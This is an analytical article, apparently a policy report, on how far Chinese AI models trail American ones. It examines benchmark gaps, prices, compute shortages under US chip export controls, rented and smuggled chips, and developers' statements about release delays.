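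Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). Earlier editions took this comparison from a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. If this edition did too, and the top models score about 1,500 points there, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Everyday questions don't separate leading models well, so the gap could still be six months on hard tasks.

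### Open models, prices and everyday use

Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. But according to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out. If so, the Chinese gap was no larger than the open-weight gap at that point. The gap seems to have narrowed, at least until the summer. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

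Open Chinese models are also cheap, though much of V4-Pro's price advantage depends on which American model a buyer would otherwise use. At advertised prices, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Across seven tests, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

A country can trail in model quality and still use AI on a large scale. More than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by June 2026, according to an official estimate in Global Times. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, has over 10 million daily users, who together consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's rate for business customers, that traffic would need 5.2 million H100 equivalents running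 continuously, nearly twice Zakaria's estimate of all the computing power Chinese companies had in April.

Most of those tokens must therefore take very little computation. An agent rereads the same text at every step, and the chips can take it from the KV cache. DeepSeek charges 1/120 as much for cached tokens as for new ones. Token counts are a poor guide to how much useful AI a country runs, and revenue is probably a better one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, though they also give many models away.

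### What developers say about delays

Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a source who partly blames the delay on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation. The source says the November rule on remote access could push the release into 2027. That rule is unlikely to have caused the original delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

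Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to the same report. That would affect its gap even if each new model were as competitive on release day as before. Suppose a model is six months behind when it comes out and the frontier keeps moving at a steady pace:

average gap = gap at release + half the time between releases

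with releases every 6 months = 6 + 3 = 9 months

with releases every 12 months = 6 + 6 = 12 months

The gap for China as a whole would grow less if other companies released models in between, but the rule affects all of them at once.

Martin Lau gave the clearest warning on record when he said Tencent's next Hunyuan model would take longer, although this was a forecast made two days after the rule's release. The warning is more credible because Tencent is a listed company with reason to reassure its investors. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the rule would not substantially hurt cloud revenue, because the cloud business mostly runs inference and its efficient models need a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*). HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent plans to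 keep capital spending near its current peak through 2027.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on its own T-Head chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that chip shortages were only partly to blame for slower releases.

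### Chips, money and talent

Chinese companies also have less money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. It also tentatively estimates that the controls make computing 60% more expensive for them. Together, these would leave them with 6.4 times less new computing power. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a rough assumption, each factor converts into months:

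months behind = 12 × ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(5)

from smaller budgets = 12 × ln(4) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 10 months

from higher prices = 12 × ln(1.6) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 3.5 months

The total of about 14 months is twice the observed gap. Good methods spread quickly between companies, and distillation also helps, so a compute shortage delays developers less than this formula implies. If the total is scaled down to match the observed gap, higher prices account for less than two months of it.

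That is probably too low. The controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can get at any price, and Tencent said in 2025 that shortages were holding back its cloud business. With more chips, companies would have earned and spent more. Smaller developers are least able to tolerate delays, because they lose money and must keep releasing models to attract investors.

Talent is the least convincing explanation for the gap. More than half of the world's leading AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees in China, and more of them now stay there to work. The AI Futures Project argues that extra talent can't make up for missing chips, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In its model, having a thousand times as many excellent researchers would make progress only 25 times faster, so a two- to fourfold talent advantage "barely even registers".

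Another interpretation of the model's numbers is that the speed-up follows the same curve throughout, in which case work would go about 1.4 times as fast with twice as many researchers and 1.9 times as fast with four times as many. Losing researchers could likewise slow the work, and a Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times fears that engineers will leave China if they can't get chips.

### Do the controls work?

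The AI Futures Project believes the chip export controls work and should be much stricter. It argues that firm enforcement would give America a strong lead lasting beyond 2035, instead of a slight one that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. American AI companies would also benefit commercially if their Chinese rivals fell behind. The best evidence for the project's view is that Chinese companies ration users, pay smugglers and warn of delays.

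Critics of the controls can reply that the gap didn't widen during four years of them. Supporters answer that China got around the controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips supply a fifth. The case for urgency also depends on when the decisive period comes. The AI Futures Project expects it in 2027 and 2028, and concedes that China will be in a strong position if it comes in the 2030s.

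Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive until November, has argued that the United States should keep China dependent on American technology, because otherwise China will develop its own. Nvidia earns money from selling chips there, but people without that interest also expect the controls to help Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers now "have the whole Chinese market". UBS, a bank, expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

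Market share can rise without any growth in production. If Chinese factories kept making 40 chips while imports fell from 60 to 4, the domestic share would rise from 40% to about 90%. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a US congressional commission on China, argues that Beijing had already decided to become independent, so selling it more chips wouldn't change its plans. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports support his argument. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks the new restrictions could speed up Chinese chipmaking but that "it is going to take a while".

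Another view is that the controls limit how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert quoted by the state newspaper Global Times, expects the gap between the best models to persist but thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI affordable. DW likewise describes Chinese companies as betting on open models that are "good enough". A gap of only six months despite a sixteenfold difference in computing power fits this view.

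Tencent expects its inference to continue on domestic chips while its training slows, whereas DeepSeek limited its users so it could keep training. The shortage constrains whichever activity a company considers less urgent or can't move to domestic chips.

### What would have happened without the controls?

No one can observe a China without export controls, but the two sides' claims imply different things about the one that exists:

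| | If the controls had done little | If they had done much | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | Companies buy all they can afford | They smuggle, rent abroad and ration users | They smuggle, rent abroad and ration users |
| New models | Delays follow money and staffing | Delays follow chip shortages | Sources blame chips and distillation limits |
| Hardware for training | Companies choose the cheapest chips | They turn to domestic chips because they must | Most still prefer Nvidia |
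| Gap with the US | Stays steady or closes | Widens, or fails to close when it otherwise would | Steady or slightly narrower until mid-2026 |

The first row is strong evidence that the controls burden Chinese developers. The steady gap in the last row is weak evidence either way. With unlimited chips, China might have caught up by now, or it might have stayed six months behind for lack of money. Europe and Japan are a partial comparison, since their developers can buy Nvidia's best chips and haven't built a frontier model either. Unrestricted access to chips is therefore not enough to catch up, though China has more AI companies and a larger home market than Japan or any European country.

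The controls also took years to have much effect. Chinese developers trained many of their 2026 models on chips they had bought earlier or rented in Southeast Asia, so the gap so far reflects leaky controls. Without rented and smuggled chips, China's computing power would fall by a factor of about 1.8. By the formula above, that would add about four months to the gap, or two if methods keep spreading as they have. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months, which is in line with this estimate.

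Even if the gap widened in 2027, the cause would be hard to identify, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months that Washington restricted remote access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expects the distillation crackdown to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips mainly to delay flagship models that need a new pre-training run. GLM-5.5 complicates that distinction, because it is a flagship model and one source partly blames the distillation safeguards for its delay.
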